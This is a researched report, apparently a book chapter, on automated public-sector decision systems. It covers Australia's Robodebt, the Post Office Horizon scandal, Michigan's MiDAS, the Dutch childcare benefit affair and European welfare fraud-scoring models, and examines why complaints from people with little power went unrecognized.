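The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026, the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigation found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Campbell and Morrison. The NACC referred nobody to prosecutors because key admissions made during the investigation are inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

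*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the latest settlement, records unlawful debts of $1.763 billion or more, demanded from about 433,000 people. The government collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it agreed to refund that money and cancel the remaining debts, and a first class action settlement in 2021 added $112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

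The second settlement, approved on 23 June 2026, is worth up to $548.5 million, including up to $475 million in compensation. People who repaid a false debt can take a fixed $1,750 or apply for an individual assessment. The Department of Social Services expects payments to begin before the end of 2026, according to its undated statement *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. The last individual payments should arrive by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme started. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

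### How separate handling loses the signal

A case worker may handle each complaint sensibly while the organization misses what the complaints show together. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the system is faulty, and a complaint like the one in front of her is twice as likely if it is. For *n* such complaints,

odds of a fault afterwards = odds beforehand × 2ⁿ

Suppose the odds that the system is at fault start at 1 to 99, and each complaint doubles them. After one complaint they are 2 to 99, or about 2 percent, so a case worker who reads it is right to think the customer is probably mistaken. Someone who pools ten complaints doubles the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 99, or about 91 percent. But if ten case workers each read one complaint, each estimates about a 2 percent chance of a fault, and nobody raises the alarm.

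This calculation assumes that the complaints are independent, meaning that one complaint does not make another more likely, whether or not the system is faulty. Ten people who copy the same campaign letter, or who call after the same television report, provide much less evidence than ten who have never heard of one another. If all ten just repeat one original complaint, the probability stays at 2 percent.

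Several people with Robodebts died by suicide, and by July 2017 the responsible minister knew of at least two whose families had named the scheme as a factor. Human Services reviewed individual cases, but according to the Royal Commission, the deaths did not lead either department to a substantive review of how it raised debts.

### When most complaints really are mistaken

Operators can fairly reply that most complaints about a large system come from user error. People forget passwords, misread letters and enter figures in the wrong box. Even in Robodebt, some recipients had been overpaid, and the Royal Commission accepted that people with irregular work could hardly avoid some inaccuracy in reporting their income. If an office gets 1,000 complaints a week and 990 are mistaken, fully investigating them at two hours each would take 2,000 hours to find ten real faults.

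The number of complaints can also be misread. The 91 percent above leaves out everyone who did not complain, which is reasonable when the evidence is in the content of each complaint, such as payslips that contradict a debt. But a count means little unless it is compared with the number a sound system would produce. Suppose an office has 1,000 customers, and 1 percent of them complain if the system is sound and 2 percent if it is faulty. If the starting probability of a fault is again 1 percent, the updated probability is as follows.

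| Complaints from 1,000 customers | Probability that the system is faulty |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% |
| 20 | 34% |
| 25 | 94% |

If a sound system would produce about ten complaints, then receiving ten is evidence that the system works. A clerk can therefore reasonably doubt a single caller, but an organization cannot justify dismissing complaints as user error if it has never worked out how many to expect.

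Robodebt's design also made a low number of complaints poor evidence that the system was working. Human Services left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters to push people online. Debt notices did not explain the calculation, so few recipients could have complained about averaging specifically. The software raised debts against people who did not reply, although many had moved house and never received the letter.

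### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in 1999. Many branch operators the Post Office blamed for false shortfalls later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having such problems. One of them, Jo Hamilton, described watching a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed the helpline's instructions.

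Telling operators they were alone kept them from pooling their complaints. An operator who believes thousands of branches use the same software without trouble will reasonably suspect that the mistake is hers, and many paid the supposed shortfalls from their own savings. The magazine Computer Weekly published seven of their stories together in May 2009, about ten years after the first installations. Operators formed a campaign group later that year. In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls.

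The law made the isolation worse. Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing this rule, partly because it believed that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or the result of wrong data entry. That reasoning applies the user-error defence to computers in general. Parliament repealed the rule, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary.

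A defendant can rebut the presumption that a computer was working properly, but needs evidence of a fault, and in the Horizon cases the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs. Operators who had been told no one else was having problems did not know what records to ask for. Each conviction or guilty plea made the software look more reliable to the next court. Robodebt put a similar burden on welfare recipients, who had to find payslips from years before to disprove an estimate based on their average income.

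In May 2024, Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds of the convictions, but it left the presumption in place. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change the presumption, which still applied when the call for evidence closed.

### Honest discounting and concealment

A helpline worker who has heard one complaint and blames the caller may be wrong, but she is acting on what she knows. Concealment means seeing evidence of a fault and keeping it from people who could act on it. The corruption findings against Withnell and Wilson concern concealment. In July 2013, a barrister, Simon Clarke, also advised the Post Office that an expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. Operators appealing against their convictions did not learn of this advice until 2020.

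Much of what happened in Robodebt is harder to classify. A manager stopped the pilot results from being sent in writing to the head of the department. Human Services hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help with the scheme but never took delivery of its critical report. In each case, as with the unfinished legal draft of 2018, an official could later say that he had never received a final document. Keeping a warning informal in this way requires no explicit lie, but it can delay recognition for as long as a lie can. The Ombudsman made a different mistake, because he had the 2014 advice and accepted a weak explanation for setting it aside.

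The remedy depends on whether people discount complaints in good faith. If they do, pooling the complaints corrects the error, because it gives them evidence they lacked. Pooling would have done little to stop Robodebt after January 2017, because the press had already pooled the complaints in public by then. Litigation ended the scheme, in a court that could rule on income averaging for everyone.

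### Pooling complaints in time

An operator can file each complaint under the system and the alleged fault as well as the customer's name. Staff can then use a CUSUM chart, like the one for invoice errors, to compare complaints per thousand decisions with the normal level. They should also check the facts in a random sample of complaints. If Human Services had obtained payslips for 50 complainants in 2016, it could have seen how often averaging was wrong without investigating thousands of cases. The person who reads the results should not work for a manager whose targets depend on the system.

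Several of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would bring scattered warnings together. Frontline staff would have a proper route for feedback, so a warning like Taylor's would not depend on her persistence. The agency would identify tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions and send them to senior officials, and the tribunal's replacement would publish those decisions. Departments would have three months to finalize draft legal advice or record why they had not. Under that rule, the department would have had to finalize the 2018 draft or explain the delay by that November, a year before the scheme ended.

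To counter concealment, the Royal Commission proposed legally requiring officials to help the Ombudsman and giving him stronger powers to obtain information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had implemented the recommendations on budget procedure and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. When an operator will not pool complaints, outside groups can, as the Australian Council of Social Service and Computer Weekly did. They can do this much earlier if the operator tells each person who complains how many others have reported the same problem.

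## Why harm to people with little power goes unrecognized

Pooling complaints works only if people complain and officials believe them. In Michigan, an automated system accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, and most of those who never appealed had done nothing wrong. Dutch parents did protest when the tax authority took back their childcare benefits, but for years officials assumed the parents were cheats. Both groups had little power, in the sense that their complaints did the operator little harm. Neither group could switch to another provider, and many people in both could not afford a lawyer.

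### Fraud findings that nobody appealed

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and set penalties, often with no human review. People had 30 days to contest a finding, according to Michigan Public (2016). After that, the state could take up to four times the disputed sum from their wages or tax refunds. The state's Auditor General found that many people had never received a notice, so the deadline could pass before they knew they had been accused.

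The auditor found that only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld. Michigan later checked 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed. MiDAS had decided 40,195 of them by itself, and the agency reversed 85 percent of those, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). People who did not appeal seem to have been almost as likely to be innocent as people who did, so appeals probably did not succeed just because innocent people were more likely to file them. The comparison is rough, because judges and agency reviewers may have applied different standards.

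Staff had some part in the other 22,589 decisions. The overall reversal rate of nearly 70 percent implies that a little over 40 percent of these were wrong too. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate but left it very high.

The better-known figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases, which Associated Press (2017) reported when the state reassigned the agency's director. Charette (2018), in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, puts the number of people wrongly accused at more than 34,000.

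MiDAS made fraud decisions on its own for 22 months, until August 2015. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press and described in Government Technology point to a data-import fault that often caused the system to accuse people without the information it needed. The records also show that officials should have known about the fault more than a year before they stopped the automatic decisions, so the agency had the evidence for more than half of the 22 months.

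### What an appeal costs

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study public administration, use the term administrative burden for what people go through to deal with the state. They divide it into the cost of learning the rules, the cost of complying with them, and the psychological cost, which includes stress and stigma. A person who cares only about money will appeal if

*p* × *D* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of winning, *D* is the sum at stake and *C* is the cost of the appeal in time, documents and legal help. Suppose 1,000 people each receive a false demand for €600, an appeal costs €500, and each person has an 80 percent chance of winning. The expected gain is €480, so nobody appeals. The agency collects €600,000 that it isn't owed and sees a perfect record. If all 1,000 shared the cost of a €20,000 test case, each would pay €20, but they would first have to find one another.

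When the sums are large, cost explains less about why harm goes unrecognized. Many Dutch parents faced demands for tens of thousands of euros and had strong reason to contest them. But the tax authority required them to prove their entitlement and often would not tell them what proof was missing, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes.

Parents who went to court usually lost, because the highest administrative court accepted the authority's strict reading of the law. A low success rate on appeal can therefore reflect a harsh rule rather than fair decisions. After parents at one childcare organization, De Parel, objected, the authority still considered 87 percent of them to have no entitlement. Officials probably showed this figure to the responsible minister, who could easily have taken it as proof of widespread fraud.

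### The Dutch all-or-nothing rule

The Netherlands has paid childcare benefit since 2005. Parents receive it in advance, and the tax authority works out the correct amount later. The benefit covers up to 96 percent of childcare costs for families on low incomes and 33.3 percent for those on high incomes, and parents pay the rest.

If a parent had not paid her full share, or a signature was missing, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. The law did not clearly require this. The authority asked the government's lawyer about it in 2009, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). He said the authority could reduce the benefit proportionally and should judge each case on its merits, but that the strict approach was "arguable". The authority chose the strict approach, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court,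 let it stand until October 2019.

Suppose two families each have childcare costs of €12,500, and each pays €100 too little.

| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit received | €12,000 | About €4,160 |
| Repayment if the benefit follows the costs actually paid | €96 | About €33 |
| Repayment under the all-or-nothing rule | €12,000 | About €4,160 |

The poorer family makes the same mistake and owes nearly three times as much. The authority could also refuse an affordable repayment plan to anyone it thought guilty of malice or gross negligence. These people had to repay everything in 24 monthly instalments, and those who couldn't might lose a car or a home. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people were labelled this way from 2012 to 2019. The government checked a random sample in 2020 and found 94 percent of the labels unjustified by the standards of that time, because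 staff had no clear evidence, had not properly recorded their reasons or had not told the parents what those reasons were.

### What the risk model did

The authority introduced a risk-classification model in 2013. Unlike Robodebt's averaging rule, it was a machine learning system, which learned from past applications that staff had classed as correct or incorrect. It scored each new application on several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. Amnesty International notes that those staff did not know why a score was high, so they could not have told a parent that her citizenship had counted against her.

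The Dutch government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This reply is weak because a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship still separates people by nationality. The Dutch data protection authority judged the use of citizenship to be discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018.

But the model was only used to select people for checks. Most of the financial ruin came from later steps in the process, and many families entered that process without being selected by the model.

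| Harm | Main source |
|---|---|
| Repaying a year's benefit over a small mistake | The authority's reading of the law, which the courts accepted |
| Losing benefits because of a suspected childcare provider | A fraud team that treated all of a provider's customers as suspects |
| Having no affordable way to repay | Labels of malice or gross negligence |
| Facing a higher chance of a check without Dutch citizenship | The risk model |
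| Facing an investigation because of other people's suspected fraud | Staff searches of the database by nationality |

In one of these searches, an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian citizens led staff to investigate all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. The authority later admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality, according to DutchNews.nl's *Civil servants ‘promised immunity from disciplinary action’ over childcare scandal* (2020). Removing citizenship from the model would have ended one form of discrimination, but parents would still have had to repay €12,000 over a missing €100.

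### Warnings from 2013 to 2019

In August 2013, officials told the social affairs minister, Lodewijk Asscher, that some of them thought full repayment was "a very harsh penalty" for parents who had not known the rules. Between December 2013 and June 2014, he received letters from and on behalf of parents who had been told to repay amounts ranging from about €8,000 to more than €30,000. He answered that he could not intervene in individual cases. Asscher later told the inquiry that these letters had been the tip of the iceberg, and that he should have asked what would follow if the parents were right.

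The tax authority's own officials tried to soften the rule in late 2014. They proposed that parents who had missed their contribution should repay only about that amount. The junior finance minister, Eric Wiebes, agreed to telephone Asscher if the social affairs ministry resisted. That ministry's officials declined to change the law in January 2015, but nobody told Wiebes, so he did not call Asscher.

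In 2014, the authority stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used a childcare provider in Eindhoven. Nearly all the parents had a second nationality, according to NL Times' *Anger over blacked-out dossiers sent to tax office profiling victims* (2019). Investigators found no evidence of fraud there, but the authority kept treating the provider's customers as suspects. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, complained to the National Ombudsman, who twice referred her back to the authority's complaints department before opening an investigation in November 2016.

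On 8 March 2017, the Council of State ruled in one family's case that the authority had broken the rules on suspending benefits. Five days later Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, told its managers in a memo that they had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. The managers met the next day and discussed how to handle the memo but not its substance. They did not follow the advice, and the memo was never added to the file with the minutes.

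The Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion in August 2017 in a report on 232 families, but officials told ministers that the Eindhoven case was isolated. In September, Wiebes told parliament there was no evidence the parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic.

The affair became widely known in 2018. Questions from journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws prompted the authority to re-examine the Eindhoven case. On 4 June 2019, Wiebes's successor, Menno Snel, learned that the reasons for suspecting the parents had been too weak. Palmen's memo came up at a crisis meeting that month but stayed secret until 2020, according to DutchNews.nl's *Senior civil servants did see ‘explosive’ benefit scandal memo* (2021). The government ended the all-or-nothing rule in December 2019, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

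The detection lag for the Eindhoven families was about three years, counting to when managers received Palmen's memo, or about five, counting to when Snel understood the case. The all-or-nothing rule stayed in force for another ten years after the government's own lawyer described a milder alternative.

### Shame, fear and disbelief

People who feel ashamed of an accusation are unlikely to compare letters with their neighbours. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second, broader inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, quotes a victim who was ashamed even though a court had rejected the fraud accusation. Most people around the victim still did not know about it. In Denmark, a person describing benefit investigations told Amnesty International that claimants were "always afraid", according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. These accounts show that shame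 and fear exist, but not how many complaints they prevent, because people who stay silent rarely appear in an inquiry.

Others speak up, but nobody believes them. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker called it testimonial injustice when a listener believes a speaker less because of prejudice about the kind of person she is. Disbelief alone doesn't qualify, since an official may have good reason to doubt a particular story.

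The Dutch record contains evidence of both disbelief and prejudice. Weekly reports from the fraud team show that staff thought it improbable that parents had acted in good faith. Civil servants called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". In 2016, Wiebes began to doubt the handling of De Parel and called in the officials responsible. Their venom toward the parents shocked him, but he came away believing that the parents were malicious.

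Prejudice was probably not the only cause. Fraud had become a national preoccupation in 2013 after a Bulgarian gang used fake addresses to claim other benefits, and officials also distrusted parents with Dutch roots. The fraud team assumed that 80 percent of the people it pursued were in the wrong, though nobody had any figures to support this. If guilty and innocent parents all deny fraud, a denial leaves the probability of guilt at 80 percent, so an official who accepted the assumption had a reason to discount what parents told him.

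One half-British mother, wrongly ordered to repay €28,000, said the tax office helped her only after she appeared on television, according to DutchNews.nl's *Good lawyers, jobs and their good names back* (2021). The facts of her case had not changed, but the publicity made it harder for the office to ignore her.

The 2024 inquiry found that all three branches of government had been "blind" to the injustice. Parliament had passed poor laws and limited access to justice, agencies had acted unlawfully, and the courts had failed to protect people despite knowing the devastating results. The Dutch House of Representatives also blamed journalists and its own members for pushing for tougher fraud policy. Parents therefore had few places to complain where they were not already suspected of fraud. The inquiry warned that the underlying patterns remained and that a similar injustice could happen again.

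### Compensation after a long delay

The government at first expected several thousand victims. More than 68,000 people came forward, and 44,000 received compensation, usually at least €30,000. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing internal documents and seven people close to the process, reported that at least 20,000 of those 44,000 had not been victims. At €30,000 each, their compensation would total at least €600 million.

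The dispute is about letters sent years earlier. The government treated parents as victims if the authority had stopped their benefits without first writing to them, because they then had no chance to respond. Officials warned from the beginning that many of these parents had received letters. The ministry assumed that its records were incomplete and decided to believe parents who said no letter had come, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Government auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records existed and had no doubt about their accuracy.

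The ministry replied that nobody could say how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file. NRC's figure is therefore an estimate from insiders. A letter also proves only that the authority warned a parent, who could still have faced an unfair demand.

Earlier discovery would have made the question much easier. In 2014 the authority could have called a few hundred families in Eindhoven and asked whether a letter had arrived. A decade later, it had to choose between old memories and records that it had given people good reason to distrust. The government began accepting parents' accounts without checking them, just as it had once rejected them. Some real victims still lacked evidence. In January 2026 the tax authority was withholding documents that explained why it had accused parents of malice or gross negligence, according to Leiden University's *Parents in Dutch child benefits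 affair penalised again* (2026).

### The British visa-streaming tool

Visa applicants have even less influence over the government that judges them, since most cannot vote in its elections. From at least 2015, the British Home Office used software to rate applications red, amber or green, according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020). Officials had to examine red applications more closely and justify any approval to a senior colleague. The full formula is secret, but one rule automatically gave a red rating to any applicant from a list of "suspect" nationalities.

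About 99.5 percent of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59 percent of red ones. This gap alone does not prove unfairness, because red applications may have been weaker. But a refusal counted as an "adverse event" against the applicant's nationality, and enough adverse events could put a nationality on the list or keep it there. The tool's ratings could therefore lead to refusals that were then used to support those ratings, and a refused applicant could not have discovered this from her own case.

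In 2017 the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration warned that the Home Office's streaming tool had in effect begun to make decisions, although the government had authorized it only to sort applications by how much scrutiny they needed. The Home Office kept using it for three more years. It agreed to stop in August 2020, after the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants went to court with help from Foxglove, a legal non-profit. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), the department denied that the tool discriminated but promised to leave nationality out while it designed a replacement. The department withdrew the tool before a hearing, so no court ruled on the claim.

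### Weak monitoring as a rival explanation

These failures may have lasted so long because operators monitor such systems badly, whoever is affected. Hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model for years without testing it on their own patients, and the cases it missed could harm rich and poor alike. The 2024 Dutch inquiry found structural deficiencies in how agencies used risk scores in general.

However, Palmen's memo, the inspector's report and Michigan's data records all gave officials evidence to act on, so poor monitoring cannot explain the delay after those warnings. Poor monitoring is also partly a result of how little power the people harmed have. In 2013, the Dutch authority received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recover that amount every year by reducing incorrect benefit payments. Its managers therefore watched closely for money wrongly paid to parents, but until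 2020 nobody checked a random sample of the malice labels to see how many parents the authority had wrongly accused.

The users affected by the faults in Claude Code had more power. Anthropic's monitoring missed those faults too, but its customers included programmers who could measure the decline, publicize it and switch to a competitor. The company explained the causes within weeks. The programmers could also see bad answers immediately, so power was not the only difference.

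A fair test would hold monitoring constant, for example by comparing how long one tax authority took to correct equally large and equally visible errors against wealthy taxpayers and against benefit claimants. If weak monitoring were the whole explanation, the two delays should be about the same. The Dutch, Michigan and British cases don't provide this comparison. They fit a mixed explanation best, in which poor monitoring keeps errors hidden, and people's lack of power matters most once they know they have been wronged and say so.

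An agency can guard against both by reviewing a random sample of decisions that nobody has appealed. If MiDAS's error rate was already 85 percent in early 2014, Michigan would have found about 170 false accusations by checking 200 unappealed decisions then.

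## Undisclosed fraud scoring in European welfare agencies

Welfare agencies in at least five European countries have used software to rank benefit recipients by how likely they are to be committing fraud or being overpaid. The agencies rarely told recipients that they were being ranked. Journalists and campaigners exposed most of the faults in these systems, in three cases more than ten years after the scoring began.

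### How a fraud score works

The Dutch city of Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients, and it scored all of them from 2017 to 2021. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes a model that used 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. The city trained the model on records of people it had already investigated, each labelled as fraud or no fraud. Training produced 500 decision trees, with each new tree correcting some of the mistakes left by the earlier ones. Each tree assigns a person a number after up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman. The software combines the 500 numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

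Officials ranked recipients by score and referred people in the top 10 percent for investigation, an average of about 1,000 a year. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. A small error could lead to a benefit cut, a large repayment demand or loss of the benefit.

CNAF, the French agency that pays family, housing and minimum-income benefits, uses a simpler formula called logistic regression, according to LeBigData's *CAF : on sait enfin comment marche l'algorithme de contrôle du RSA*. Each fact about a household has an odds ratio, and the software multiplies them:

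odds of an overpayment = baseline odds × OR₁ × OR₂ × …

Suppose the baseline odds are 2 to 98, a probability of 2 percent, and a household has two traits with odds ratios of 2 and 3. Its odds become 12 to 98, a probability of about 11 percent. The real model is designed to detect likely overpayments of more than €600 over six months, according to Clubic's *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles*. It therefore predicts errors, intentional or not. CNAF calculates more than 13 million scores a month, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

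### When scoring began and how the faults came out

| System | In use from | First signal | Exposure | Means of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAF, France | 2010 | 2016 study of who was checked | November 2023 | Old code, obtained by request and run on simulated households |
| Försäkringskassan, Sweden | 2013 | 2018 report by its supervisory authority | November 2024 | The authority's dataset, obtained by request |
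| Rotterdam, Netherlands | 2017 | 2021 auditors' findings | March 2023 | The model itself, obtained by request |
| DUO, Netherlands | 2012 | Not established | June 2023 | Reporters' questions to students' lawyers |
| Udbetaling Danmark | 2010s | Not established | November 2024 | Research by Amnesty International |
| Department for Work and Pensions, UK | By 2022 | February 2024 internal analysis | December 2024 | The analysis, obtained by request |

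Nobody has dated the onset of harm in any of these systems, so the gaps between first use and exposure are upper limits.

### Testing Rotterdam's model on invented people

Lighthouse Reports (2023), a non-profit newsroom that published its findings with Wired, sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries and appealed refusals in many of them. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over a working model.

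1. They asked for technical documents. The city sent the code used to build the model, a list of the variables and its own evaluations.
2. They kept negotiating for the trained model, a file that anyone with the right software can run. The city agreed in autumn 2022.
3. They asked for the training data. The city refused on privacy grounds and sent charts instead, but the web page containing the charts also held the real records, without names. The city later confirmed that this was an accident.
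4. They made two copies of the records and changed one fact for everyone. In one copy all the people were men, and in the other they were all women.
5. They ran both copies through the model and counted how many people scored above the cut-off for the riskiest tenth of the original records.

About 11 percent of people in the all-female copy scored above the cut-off, compared with 9 percent in the all-male copy. Since nothing else differed, gender must have changed the scores. The reporters also combined several traits to create typical claimants.

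| Invented group | Compared with | Times as likely to be flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 1.25 |
| People with poor Dutch | People with good Dutch | 2.2 |
| Mothers in financial difficulty | Men with the opposite traits | Almost 3 |
| Migrant mothers | Single Dutch men | More than 5 |

Changing one fact at a time can also show that a trait matters less than it seems. In the real records, parents were above the cut-off almost 1.7 times as often as their share of the records would suggest. When the reporters changed every record to show a parent of one child, the figure was 1.09, so most of the excess came from other traits that parents tend to share.

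The reporters couldn't check whether the groups flagged more often also broke the rules more often, because Rotterdam withheld the labels. Some of their invented people may also have had combinations of traits that rarely occur in reality. But the training data are a separate reason to distrust the scores. Age was by far the most important variable, and younger people scored higher. The data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample of the same total size would have included about 880.

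The city's own evaluation found that the model, which needed 315 facts about every recipient, was 50 percent better than random selection. Random checks had found some breach of the rules in about 21 percent of cases, so if "better" refers to the hit rate, the model's would have been about 32 percent, a modest gain given how much data it needed.

Rotterdam could have found much of this itself, because its code included a script to test whether the model flagged too many people of a given age, gender, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that it had not used the script. In 2021, government-backed auditors found that residents couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results, according to the Wired story carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city then suspended the model, having changed the variables four times without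 removing the bias. It told Braun and colleagues that its own tests had led to similar conclusions. In 2023, it was designing a replacement.

Simpler tools are easier to reconstruct. For two decades, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities scored claimants with the *fraudescorekaart*, a spreadsheet with a short script. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how reporters obtained it and rebuilt its calculations.

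### Old code and a court case in France

The French investigation started with rumours around 2022, when claimants' groups told La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights organization, that an algorithm seemed to pick the same people repeatedly, especially those on minimum income. According to Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*, the sociologist Vincent Dubois had already worked with CNAF in 2016 to study which groups it checked, but La Quadrature du Net wanted the exact criteria. CNAF refused to release its code, arguing that doing so would undermine the fight against fraud.

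The group appealed to CADA, the commission that gives opinions on access to official documents. In December 2022, CADA said that CNAF could keep the current version secret but had to release old ones. CNAF supplied the 2011 and 2014 versions but blacked out some criteria that were still in use. In simulations, households with more signs of hardship scored higher, and receiving disability benefit could also raise the score. La Quadrature du Net published the results in November 2023, and Lighthouse Reports and Le Monde published their own investigation weeks later.

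In October 2024, fifteen organizations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring. Ten more joined in January 2026. One dispute is whether the score counts as a decision, because EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions. CNAF says an inspector decides whether to open a check. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) replies that inspectors work from a list sorted by score. It quotes the published minutes of CNAF's own ethics committee, which record that inspectors check nearly all the files in the top 1 percent. In 2023 the EU's highest court treated a German credit score as a decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. The CNAF minutes also record a "real risk" that a court would treat CNAF's score the same way.

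CNAF says scores trigger less than 1 percent of its checks, while the claimants count 254,158 score-triggered checks in 2021, equivalent to 1.9 percent of households. Both figures can be right, because CNAF counted 31.5 million checks of all kinds in 2024, more than two per household.

The other dispute is over discrimination. An internal CNAF study of all 2024 benefit recipients found that people receiving minimum income, lone-parent or disabled-child benefits were over-represented in the top 5 percent of scores. CNAF told the court that the study was unreliable and that any selection method would put more pressure on some groups than on others. It acknowledged that its targeting tends to affect low-income households more than better-off ones. Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* reports that France's public rights ombudsman, the Défenseur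 des droits, found that "a presumption of indirect discrimination seems established".

CNAF's argument has some merit, since people whose benefits change with their income have more chances to be overpaid. But to show that the higher scores are justified, CNAF would need to compare them with error rates among randomly selected households. It had earlier confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias. The internal study dates from 2025, and according to a French parliamentary amendment, the scoring had begun fifteen years earlier.

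On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the code of a new version of its scoring algorithm, which leaves out nationality, sex and address. The claimants in the court case say the same groups are still over-represented. They expected a hearing in spring 2026, but it is unclear whether the court has ruled since. In November, La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a separate case over benefit checks that the police request.

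### A supervisor's dataset in Sweden

Försäkringskassan, the Swedish social insurance agency, began scoring applicants in 2013, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. One model covered the benefit for parents who stay home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports first asked about the agency's models in October 2021. It spent three years on requests, nearly all of which the agency refused, and went to court twice. As an experiment, the reporters asked for figures the agency had already published in its annual reports, and the agency said they were confidential, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*.

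The reporters got around these refusals through ISF, the authority that supervises the agency. In 2018, ISF had concluded that the model did not treat applicants equally, and the agency had rejected its analysis. ISF gave the reporters the underlying dataset when they asked for it, although Försäkringskassan had refused to. It covered 6,129 investigations from 2017, 5,082 selected by the model and 1,047 selected at random. Unlike the Rotterdam data, it included the results of the investigations. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet compared groups in two ways.

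| Group | Compared with | Times as likely to be selected | Times as likely to be selected if they had made no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | More than 1.5 | More than 1.7 |
| Foreign background | Swedish background | About 2.5 | 2.4 |
| No university degree | University degree | More than 3.3 | More than 3 |
| Income below the median | Income above the median | About 3 | More than 3 |

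In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, so there was no good reason to select them more often. The results for people with a foreign background are harder to judge. When the model flagged them, investigators were 1.2 times as likely to find a mistake as when it flagged people with a Swedish background. But a model can have a higher hit rate for one group and still wrongly flag more of its members. If it flags 25 of 1,000 people in one group and is right about 15, and flags 10 of 1,000 in another and is right about 5, it has wrongly flagged 10 people in the first group and 5 in the second. Judging such a result depends on how much weight one gives to efficient checks and how much to protecting innocent applicants.

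After the 2018 report, the agency designed its own fairness test. A group failed the first stage only if its share of the people the model selected was double or half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differed by more than 30 percentage points. If women made up half the random sample, the model could select almost four women for every man and still pass. When the reporters ran the 2017 data through the test, the model passed. It isn't known whether the agency ever used the test.

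The agency didn't dispute the reporters' analysis but said that being selected was no disadvantage, because a human investigator made the final decision. However, some parents went without payments while they waited for that decision. In June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection, citing the Lighthouse Reports article. Försäkringskassan stopped using the model that summer, about seven years after its supervisor's warning. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case that November without deciding whether the scoring had been lawful. The agency told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to check its compliance with the EU's AI Act, and that it had no plans to bring it back because employers now send it data on absences.

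### Student grants, Denmark and Britain

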